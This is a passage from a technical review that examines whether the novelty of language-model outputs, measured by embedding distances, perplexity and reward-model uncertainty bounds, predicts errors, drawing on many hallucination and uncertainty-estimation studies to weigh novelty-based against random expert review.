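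Newer models still recall rare facts less reliably than popular ones, although the gap is smaller than in older models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Rare facts came from the least-viewed fifth of pages and popular facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the stored rare facts and 84.6 per cent of the stored popular ones. With reasoning, it recalled about 83 and 96 per cent.

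Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern in a task where models write more than a one-line answer. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

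where $P$ is the size of the model, $S$ is the number of academic works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. If a model scores 0.50 on one topic, the formula predicts about 0.61 on a topic with ten times as many works. A model ten times the size would score about 0.81 on the original topic. Size and frequency together explained 60 per cent of the variation.

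The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But across all 24 topics, its score had a correlation of only 0.02 with topic frequency, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models. A strong model may therefore do badly on a very rare topic without getting steadily worse as topics become rarer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) also reports lower accuracy on rare subjects in continuous prose. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies, a smaller share of its claims was correct for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones.

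### Why facts seen once lead to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. The argument concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from anything else it has learned. It starts from Alan Turing's estimate of the chance of encountering something new. If 20 per cent of the examples in a sample have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next example will be new is also about 20 per cent. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess, and it will almost always guess wrong.

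For a model that has trained on $N$ examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of examples whose prompt appears only once with an answer, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With 100 million examples and $s$ at 20 per cent, a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18 per cent of prompts.

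The result applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. A model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer be calibrated in the sense the proof uses. Later training can teach a model to do this, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it by giving no credit for admitting ignorance. They list unfamiliar prompts as a separate possible cause of error. Their example is a question asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training data and cause some models to answer wrongly.

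### A rare fact in an ordinary sentence

A wrong output may look as familiar as a correct one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A correct answer would have had the same format and a similar embedding, so a score based on distance from a reference set could not be expected to separate it from the wrong ones. If the score also covers the prompt, the unusual name might raise it, but equally for right and wrong answers.

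Wrong answers can look more familiar than right ones. When Smith and colleagues had Qwen3 8B, a small model, supply 236 references, it used only 62 different surnames for first authors, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Eight of the nine political science references from an even smaller model were the same book with different years. A reference to an obscure paper by an author with a rare surname would probably have had a higher novelty score and been more likely to be real.

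Unfamiliar wording does not seem to cause many errors of this kind either. Calderon and colleagues asked each question once in words close to the original article and once in a more natural form, and found no significant difference in 104 comparisons. However, reversing the question lowered GPT-5's recall of stored facts from 82.9 per cent to 74 per cent. For example, a question that followed the order of the article asked where a band played its first concert, and the reversed question asked which band played its first concert there. The two questions share most of their words, so a sentence embedding would probably place them close together.

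A team that wants to use the link between rarity and error should therefore measure the subject's rarity directly. Page views and counts of published works are crude but available measures. A finer one is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the correct answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that when this number was below five, the number of documents mentioning either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy. But a reviewer who doesn't know the correct answer can't count documents that contain it. The team could instead count documents that mention both the subject and the policy's answer, which would measure how unusual the claim is, whatever the wording.

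### Token distances from good responses

Embedding distances can predict errors better if the reference set contains only good responses. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, built a score in this way:

1. Collect a set of prompts, the model's responses and a judgement of how good each response is.
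2. Take the internal vectors of every token in the good responses, and compute their mean and covariance matrix at each layer.
3. For a new response, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer, then average the distances over the tokens. A relative version subtracts the distance to tokens from background responses.
4. Reduce the averages from all the layers to ten numbers, and train a linear regression to predict the quality of a response from them.

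Because the method averages distances instead of vectors, opposite deviations in different tokens do not cancel out.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets covering summarisation, long and short answers, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. To evaluate it, they discarded the most suspicious responses first and tracked the average quality of the rest. A random order scores 0 on this measure and a perfect order scores 1.

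Distances based on the average vector of a whole response scored close to or below 0 on most datasets. They did better only on a set of school mathematics problems, where they still did worse than the probability the model had assigned to its response. The reference and test responses in these tests came from the same dataset, so the result agrees with the near-zero correlation among BBC summaries.

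The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using the relative version of the token distances. The first column of figures is for the probability of the response alone, the second is for the regression on distances, and the third is for the regression on both.

| Task | Probability | Distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of BBC articles (XSum) | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
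| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The improvement is large for medical, mathematical and exam questions. For trivia, where errors on rare facts should be most common, distances did much worse than probability and added almost nothing when combined with it. One would expect this if invented facts appear in otherwise ordinary sentences.

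These results do not show that novelty predicts error, because the method uses correctness labels twice. It first uses them to choose the reference set, which contains only good responses. When the researchers fitted the mean and covariance to all responses instead, performance fell, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the medical and misconception questions. The method then uses the labels to train a regression that predicts error from the distances. This regression does not have to treat a greater distance as a sign of error. If wrong answers in the training set happen to lie closer to the mean at some layer, it learns to treat closeness at that layer as a sign of error.

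Error predictors often transfer poorly to new tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues repeated the test after training the regression on every dataset except the one being tested. The score for the version that used both distances and probability fell from 0.575 to 0.304 on medical questions and from 0.353 to 0.122 on misconceptions, both below the score for probability alone. Another way of combining the two transferred better and had the best average rank of the methods tested in this setting. So the labels help less with the new kinds of output that a novelty score is supposed to find than with the kinds reviewers have already judged.

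The method may still be worth trying for a team that has judged a few hundred outputs. On most of the datasets, 200 to 500 labelled examples worked only slightly less well than several thousand. Computing the scores added 5 to 8 per cent to response generation time. A version for individual claims was weaker on its own. With Mistral 7B, its AUROC for separating false claims from true ones was 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim and 0.716 for a more refined probability score. Combining distances with the refined score raised the AUROC to 0.750.

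### Distance to correct and incorrect answers

A novelty score based on a reference set of good responses still ranks harmless novelties highly. Adding a second reference set of wrong answers can correct this. Suppose that along some direction correct answers have mean 0, incorrect answers have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A new answer at −3 has a squared distance of 9 from the correct answers, so a novelty score ranks it above an answer at 2, which has a squared distance of 4. The squared distance from the incorrect answers is 25 for the answer at −3 and 0 for the answer at 2, where incorrect answers are most common. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives −16 and 4, which reverses the ranking. This difference is the relative Mahalanobis distance, with the wrong answers as the background set.

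Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use distances from both correct and incorrect answers. For each token, they measure how much the parts of the network thought to store facts change the token's vector, how far the vector turns from layer to layer, and how closely it lines up with the average directions for correct and incorrect answers. They compute the Mahalanobis distance from these measurements to those for each group of answers. A separately trained model combines the two distances with the token's probability.

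The table gives AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones with Gemma 3 4B. The token distance is the relative version from Vazhentsev and colleagues, without the regression.

| Task | Perplexity | Token distance | Two distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Simple questions about Wikidata | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
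| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Without the regression, token distance did worse than guessing on three of the six tasks, even though the method calls for a reference set of good responses. It did better with Llama 3 8B, scoring 0.54 to 0.71, so the result depends on the model. Training the final step does not by itself explain the combined score's advantage, because performance often fell when Xu and colleagues trained a similar step on perplexity and the other single scores. But they did not test a trained version of token distance this way, and the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the second distance and how much from the new measurements.

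Like the regression, the method needs labels, and it uses half of each dataset to build the two reference sets. Xu and colleagues also define questions that the model answers wrongly as out-of-distribution. This makes unfamiliar answers wrong by definition, so the results cannot show whether answers that are unfamiliar in the ordinary sense tend to be wrong.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, also borrow a method from OOD detection and change the reference set. Theirs consists of prompts that the model answers acceptably in at least 18 of 20 attempts. For a new prompt, they use scores that mostly measure how much repeated answers disagree, and compare each score with those of the $n$ reference prompts:

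$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference prompts scoring at least as high}}{1 + n}$$

If 9 of 999 reference prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, $q$ is 0.01, and the new prompt is unusual compared with prompts the model can answer. Language models present a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because a language model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, even though the prompt is equally novel both times.

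### Error rates by level of novelty

The most direct way to test whether unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong would be to sort a current model's outputs by novelty, divide them into ten equal groups and have experts measure the error rate in each. None of these studies reports such a test. Smith et al. and Calderon et al. come closest, but they sort by the popularity of the topic or page, which is a weak indicator of how unusual an output's text is.

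A team could run the test on its own queue, but it would need about 680 judged outputs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 15 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing only the most and least novel tenths would take nearly seven weeks at 200 outputs a week. The reviewers should not see the novelty scores. The team should also run the comparison within one type of task. Otherwise the most novel outputs might have a higher error rate only because more of them are, for example, database queries, which may be harder to write than refund letters.

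## Familiar errors, harmless novelties and a fixed review budget

Most errors may be in familiar outputs even if novel outputs are wrong more often, because there are many more familiar ones. Suppose 300 of the assistant's 10,000 weekly outputs are wrong and 500 are novel. If 30 of the errors are in novel outputs, the other 270 are in familiar ones, although the error rate is 6 per cent for novel outputs and 2.8 per cent for familiar ones. Experts who read a random 200 outputs find 6 errors on average, so choosing 200 by novelty improves on random review only if they find more than 6.

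### The yield of a novelty queue

If a perfect detector sends the experts 200 novel outputs, they find 12 errors, twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. They see none of the 270 errors in familiar outputs. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because once the experts have read all 500 novel outputs, they have to pick familiar ones at random. To find half of all the errors, they would need to read about 4,700 outputs, compared with 5,000 with random selection throughout.

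A more realistic detector might catch 80 per cent of novel outputs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of familiar ones. It would flag 875 outputs, of which 400 are novel and 475 are familiar. Experts who read a random 200 of the 875 would find about 8.6 errors, so this detector keeps less than half of the perfect detector's advantage over random review.

The result reverses if most novel outputs are harmless. The last column of the table shows the case where there are still 300 errors in total but only 1.5 per cent of novel outputs are wrong.

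| How the team picks 200 outputs | Errors found if 6% of novel outputs are wrong | Errors found if 1.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 6 |
| With the imperfect detector | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| With the perfect detector | 12 | 3 |

In the last column, the better the detector, the fewer errors the experts find. A formula covers all these cases. Let $\pi$ be the share of reviewed outputs that are novel, $\nu$ the share of all outputs that are novel, and $e_N$ and $e_F$ the error rates of novel and familiar outputs. The difference in yield between novelty review and random review is

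$$(\pi - \nu)(e_N - e_F)$$

For the imperfect detector in the middle column, this is $(0.457 - 0.05)(0.06 - 0.028)$, or about 0.013, which is 2.6 more errors per 200 outputs reviewed than under random review. If a detector raises the share of novel outputs in the queue, novelty review finds more errors than random review exactly when novel outputs are wrong more often than familiar ones.

The formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to flag right and wrong outputs within each group, which can fail if, for instance, being garbled raises an output's score. The general condition is that the detector must flag a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones. In the example, it flags 12.5 per cent of the wrong outputs and 8.6 per cent of the right ones. A team could check whether the condition holds by scoring a random sample of outputs that experts have already read, although a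 week's sample of 200 would contain only about 6 errors.

### When some errors are worse than others

Counting errors gives a refund letter that is a pound out the same weight as a database query that deletes customer records. Multiplying each group's error rate by the average harm from an error in that group accounts for severity. If only 1.5 per cent of novel outputs are wrong, novelty review breaks even when the average novel error does slightly more than twice as much harm as the average familiar one.

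One severe failure can do more damage than all the other errors in the table. Under random review, each output has a 2 per cent chance of being among the 200 reviewed. For a novel output, the perfect detector raises that chance to 40 per cent and the imperfect one to 18 per cent. If a single novel output would do as much damage as 1,000 ordinary errors, random review prevents damage equal to that of 20 ordinary errors on average, the imperfect detector about 180 and the perfect detector 400.

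This argument holds only if most grave failures are novel, and they may not be, because familiar errors repeat. A wrong refund rule that affects 200 letters every week may do more harm than one bad query. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, criticise an earlier search method for valuing a very rare error the same as one in a dense region of the data, where many similar inputs may fail in the same way.

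A team also has to decide how much more weight to give rare errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, value an error by the logarithm of the number of checks it would normally take to find one. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, finding an error takes about 100 checks at 99 per cent confidence and about 3 at 65 per cent. The rarer error is about 35 times as hard to find but is valued only 4.4 times as highly. They chose the logarithm to keep a search from using its whole budget on extremely rare errors. This suits a study of a classifier's weaknesses, but a team worried about deleted records should use its own estimate of the damage.

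### Confident errors in language models

The 270 familiar errors in the example were an assumption. The closest evidence that real models make many such errors comes from studies of hallucinations (false statements) that models produce with high confidence.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time, then put each one in a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers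 still counted as certain.

Many of the same questions produced confident errors again when the researchers used a different prompt, about two students preparing for a test, so the errors were not random noise. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random sets of wrong answers of the same size.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that 9 to 43 per cent of hallucinations on questions the model could answer were highly certain. It also tested whether the models had the right information by adjusting their internal activations towards correct answers. This removed up to 22 per cent of these hallucinations, but less than 8 per cent of those on questions the model consistently got wrong. Some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but failed disproportionately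 on the confident ones.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their assistant versions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The Qwen3-8B base model gave 50 such answers and its assistant version gave 1,768. Across the five pairs, the assistant versions gave 10 to 35 times as many as their base models.

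Models can also be confident when they make errors in longer reasoning. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open-weight models state their confidence at each step of a mathematics problem. At the first wrong step in 2,017 failed solutions, average stated confidence was between 95.1 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the model. Stated confidence would probably also be high at the false step in the proof about $\sqrt{8}$.

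### From confident errors to familiar ones

A model can be certain about a subject even if that subject hardly appears in its training data. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, rather than for the most popular ones.

When perplexity is the novelty score, confident errors are also familiar ones. An average token probability of 0.95 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, so a queue ordered by perplexity would put these errors near the bottom. For distance scores, showing that confident errors are familiar also requires evidence that the wrong outputs lie no farther from the reference set than the right ones.

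In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested how well 46 scores track hallucinations across 12 combinations of four tasks and three models. The tasks included short factual answers, long articles and questions about things that do not exist. Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations. The researchers suggest that hallucinated responses come from the same model as the correct ones and so need not be unusual in its representations. They add that a different layer or background set might have given better results. The models, from the Mistral 7B and Llama 2 families, are also old.

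The probability of the whole response was a strong baseline on many of the combinations and needed little compute, so novelty review may work better than random review but worse than reading the least probable outputs first. No score was reliable on every combination, however. When Llama 2 13B was meant to stick to a supplied document, the length of the response alone predicted its errors best.

A study of wording supports this. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) collected 3,019 confident short answers, 2,161 of them wrong, from the language model that Apple supplies to app developers. A classifier trained on 15 properties that a user could observe, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.55. The properties are surface features rather than embeddings, so the result rules out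 only the simplest novelty scores.

Whether errors look unusual can depend on how common they are. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) compared sampled answers in groups with different rates of hallucination. Hallucinations lay farther from the consensus of the answers than correct ones did where hallucinations were rare, but closer to it where they were common. Similarly, if a reference set contains many unnoticed errors, a correct answer could be the one that looks unusual.

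When a model gives a common answer in place of a rare one, the error is almost certain to look familiar. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of sentences correctly when the right answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable. The paper attributes this to models producing a similar but more probable sentence instead. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) deliberately produced a related effect by fine-tuning five models on unbalanced data. The more the common pattern outnumbered the rare one, the more often the models hallucinated.

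*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which tested models that operate a computer through its screen, provides evidence on the other side. Across five combinations of model and dataset, relative Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.86, while the plain distance ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. Choosing where to click is very different from writing prose, and errors there may be easier to detect from the model's representations. For text, the evidence favours the view that many errors look familiar, but a team would have to measure how many of its own do.

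### The search for unknown unknowns

Researchers working on classifiers faced this problem before language models were widely used. They called errors made with low confidence "known unknowns" and errors made with high confidence "unknown unknowns". Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes why people miss the high-confidence errors. For example, a person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the model's confidence is low.

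Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to find such errors. Their two classifiers screened web pages for hate speech and adult content for advertisers. Hate speech made up less than 0.1 per cent of pages, so they estimated that someone reading at random would have to check about 20,000 pages to find one that a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy had wrongly passed. Instead, workers submitted pages they thought would fool the classifier. They earned up to 50 cents for each success, with higher payments when the classifier had been confident.

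The baseline was a sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores, which finds more errors than a random sample. For adult content, the classifier was wrong about 16 per cent of the sampled pages and more than 25 per cent of the pages that workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9 and 27 per cent. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found.

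These errors had patterns in common, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well. The experiment shows that people can find confident errors by looking for them, but it doesn't test novelty scores. The workers could also search the whole web, whereas a reviewer has to choose from outputs the policy has already produced.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, did compare a search with novelty scores. In one of their four datasets, the training photographs showed only black dogs and cats of other colours, so a classifier could learn to tell the animals apart by colour and confidently label a white dog as a cat. Their method had these steps:

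1. Group the test items by their features and by the classifier's confidence.
2. Check one item from each group.
3. Choose the next group by how many errors it has produced so far, with a bonus for groups that have had few checks.
4. Check a random item from that group, update the totals and repeat until the budget runs out.

The budget covered a fifth of the confidently labelled items. The alternatives to the adaptive method were random checking, checking the least confident items, and two novelty rules. One rule picked the items with the greatest average distance from the training data, and the other picked those farthest from their nearest training item. The adaptive method came closest to an ideal search on all four datasets, even though it had no access to the training data, which both novelty rules used.

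This result counts against novelty review, because the errors came from kinds of item that were missing from the training data, where distance ought to help most. In the photographs, the adaptive search kept returning to white and brown dogs and soon moved away from white cats, which were in the classifier's training data. Unlike the adaptive search, the novelty rules never used the reviewers' verdicts. They also measured distance using word counts and patches of images, and modern embeddings might do better.

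The adaptive search had its own weakness because it kept finding the same error. On the photographs, Bansal and Weld found that the first five errors from an ideal version of the search were mostly pictures of similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. They proposed scoring a set of errors by how much of the test data lies close to at least one of them. On that measure, their method beat the adaptive search by 24 to 46 per cent.

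Maurer and Bennette reran the comparison on the same four datasets and found that checking the least confident items scored higher still on Bansal and Weld's measure. Bansal and Weld had found the opposite. Maurer and Bennette think the measure gives too much credit for large numbers of easy errors. They also object to counting every confident error as a discovery, since a classifier that is 65 per cent confident should be wrong 35 per cent of the time. Someone studying the classifier learns more from a group of items whose error rate exceeds what its confidence implies, but a team trying to keep bad outputs from customers also wants to catch the expected errors.

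### Errors without precedent

Defenders of novelty review can argue that even if most errors are familiar, a team has other ways to find those. A mistake that affects 1 per cent of outputs has an 87 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 200. Once an expert has spotted it, the team can search for similar outputs or write an automatic check. The team can't do this for a failure nobody has seen before. If a new kind of failure occurs in one output a week, random review takes 50 weeks on average to find it. If the failure looks novel, the imperfect detector takes between five and six weeks and the perfect one takes two and a half.

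This is the best argument for spending part of the budget on novelty, but it is weakened by how well the other methods work. One of the better ones is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model five more times, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. Having the model decline to answer when its samples disagreed cut its rate of confident answers to questions with false premises from 75 per cent to 3 per cent.

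But sampling a model repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the assistant models repeated exactly the same false answer in 68 per cent of cases. A measure of how much answers differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the assistant versions, where 0.5 is chance level.

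Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated errors that rewording can fix from those that it can't. They asked two models each question in up to 30 paraphrases and with several instructions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 per cent of the errors persisted under every version of the question. Letting the model write "I don't know" reduced that to 4 per cent, because the model then expressed doubt at least once on most of those questions. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the persistent errors that remained, although results varied widely between detectors. Methods that are cheaper to run are least likely to catch familiar errors of this kind.

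The reply also assumes that a new kind of error produces a new kind of text. Suppose the company changes its definition of an "active customer" and nobody tells the assistant. Its reports will be wrong in a way that no expert has seen, but they will use the same words as last week's correct reports. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on similar cases, where the answer depended on a definition that the model did not have. When the question gave a common word a special meaning, three measures of confidence did about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.56. A novelty score would probably do no better on those reports, so a team that uses one still needs to read some randomly chosen outputs.

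## Whether distance from training data predicts reward-model error

A reward model errs when it scores an output too high or too low, for example by giving a low reward to a correct database query or a high reward to a wrong refund letter. The third premise implies that these errors grow as outputs get farther from the reward model's training data.

### A bound for linear rewards

A standard reward model multiplies each entry of an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this structure to derive a limit on the model's error. Let $e$ be the last-layer embedding of a prompt and response, and let $\hat\phi$ be the learned weights. Suppose the true reward is also a weighted sum of the same entries, with unknown weights $\phi^*$. The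 error is then

$$|r^* - \hat r| = |(\phi^* - \hat\phi)^\top e|$$

so it depends on how wrong the weights are in the direction of $e$. The training data restrict the weights more in some directions than in others. A matrix summarises how much data there is in each direction:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum covers every response in the training set, preferred or rejected, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that guarantees an inverse. A statistical argument then shows that, with a probability one can choose in advance,

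$$(\phi^* - \hat\phi)^\top M (\phi^* - \hat\phi) \le b^2$$

The number $b$ depends on the data and grows with the chosen probability. The condition allows large errors in the weights only in directions where $M$ is small.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Multiplying one vector by $M^{1/2}$ and the other by $M^{-1/2}$ leaves their product unchanged, so

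$$|(\phi^* - \hat\phi)^\top e| = \left|\left(M^{1/2}(\phi^* - \hat\phi)\right)^\top \left(M^{-1/2} e\right)\right| \le b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

For example, let $M$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, so that the training data cover the first direction much better than the second. An output with embedding (1,0) has a bound of $b\sqrt{1/100}$, or $0.1b$. An output with embedding (0,1) has a bound of $b$, which is ten times as wide, although both embeddings have the same length.

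If the training embeddings have a mean of zero, the square root is roughly the unsquared Mahalanobis distance divided by the square root of the number of training responses, so four times as much data halves it. A team can compute $M^{-1}$ once for an existing reward model, and scoring each new output then takes little compute.

This width is measured from the origin, whereas Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean. In the earlier example with two groups of outputs around (−5,0) and (5,0), the width is zero at the midpoint, where there are no outputs. That is correct if the reward is linear, because any weights give an output at the origin a reward of zero. If the true reward is not linear, the error at the midpoint can be large.

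### What the bound leaves open

A wide bound allows a large error but does not imply one. In the example, let $b$ be 1 and suppose the learned weights are off by (0.1, 0), which just satisfies the condition. The familiar output at (1,0) then has an error of 0.1, and the unfamiliar output at (0,1) has no error, although its bound is 1. Weights that are off by (0,1) also just satisfy the condition, but they give the familiar output no error and the unfamiliar output an error of 1.

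Outputs far from the training data have larger errors when averaged over all the ways the weights could be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, includes a Bayesian method in which a square root of the same form is the standard deviation of the reward. But a team usually has one reward model with one set of wrong weights, which makes similar errors on similar outputs. It might score all of this week's database queries accurately or overrate all of them, and an expert could find out which by checking a few.

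Zhang and colleagues also assume that the true reward is linear in the embedding. They justify this with theory about infinitely wide networks, which leaves a remainder that they cover by adding a constant to the bound. They drop the constant when comparing outputs because it is the same for all of them. However, the constant is only an upper limit on the remainder, which can differ between outputs. If the constant were 5 and the widths ran from 0.1 to 1, the full bounds would run from 5.1 to 6, and ranking outputs by width would be of little use for comparing their errors.

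No bound of this kind helps when the embedding omits something that affects the reward. Suppose the correct proof about $\sqrt{8}$ deserves a reward of 2, the false one deserves −4, and both have the same embedding. The model gives both proofs the same reward, so it is wrong by at least 3 for one of them. Both proofs also have the same width, which will be small if the training data contain many similar proofs.

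Biased labels cause a different failure. The statistical argument allows for random mistakes by raters but assumes that their preferences follow the true reward on average. If raters consistently add half a point for a confident tone, the learned weights approach weights that include that bonus. Collecting 100 times as much data narrows the bound to a tenth of its width but leaves the half-point error, because the bound now limits the distance from the raters' reward rather than from the true reward.

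Another problem is that $M$ adds up single responses, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. Suppose the first entry of the embedding represents length and every training pair consists of two equally long responses, with embeddings like (10,1) and (10,0). Each pair adds 200 to $M$ in the direction of length. But length cancels out of the difference between the two scores, so the data contain no information about its weight. The learned weight could be badly wrong while the bound stays narrow. The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by building its matrix from the differences between paired embeddings, which here are zero in the direction of length.

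Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, raise a related objection to measuring the uncertainty of a single reward. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Scores of 3 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 103 and 101, so preference data can be used to check the gap between two scores but not either score alone. To bound the error in the gap, one replaces $e$ with the difference between the two embeddings. With the matrix from the example, two unfamiliar queries at (0,10) and (0,10.1) each have a width of $10b$, but the gap between them has a width of only $0.1b$. A reward model can therefore rank two unfamiliar outputs correctly even when neither score means much on its own.

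### A test with known rewards

Testing the bound requires the true reward, which nobody knows for human preferences. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a larger reward model, built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, in place of human judges. They used its scores to label pairs of responses from two datasets, conversations with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts, and flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the labelled pairs. It predicted the preferred response in 69 per cent of new conversation pairs and 76 per cent of new summary pairs.

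They then trained a policy against the smaller model for 1,500 steps, recording its outputs every ten steps. On both datasets, the width rose as the gap between the two models' rewards grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models predicted the gap less well, especially for the summaries, where it did not rise steadily with the gap.

The test suited the bound in two ways. Random flips are the kind of label noise that the theory allows for, and they create no shared bias. The "true" reward also came from a network much like the one being tested, so the smaller model's embeddings probably contained most of what determined it, which may not be so for human judgements. The width and the gap both grew during training, so anything else that changed steadily, such as output length, might have tracked the gap too. A review team needs to know whether the outputs with the largest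 widths in a single week have the least accurate rewards, and a trend over training does not show that.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is an early study with human preference labels. It tested one small reward model trained to judge English summaries. The researchers made the model's inputs unfamiliar by machine-translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher reward, and calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

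| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy much more than unfamiliar prompts did, so a novelty score based only on the prompt would have missed most of the effect. Translation can garble a summary, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from damaged text rather than unfamiliarity.

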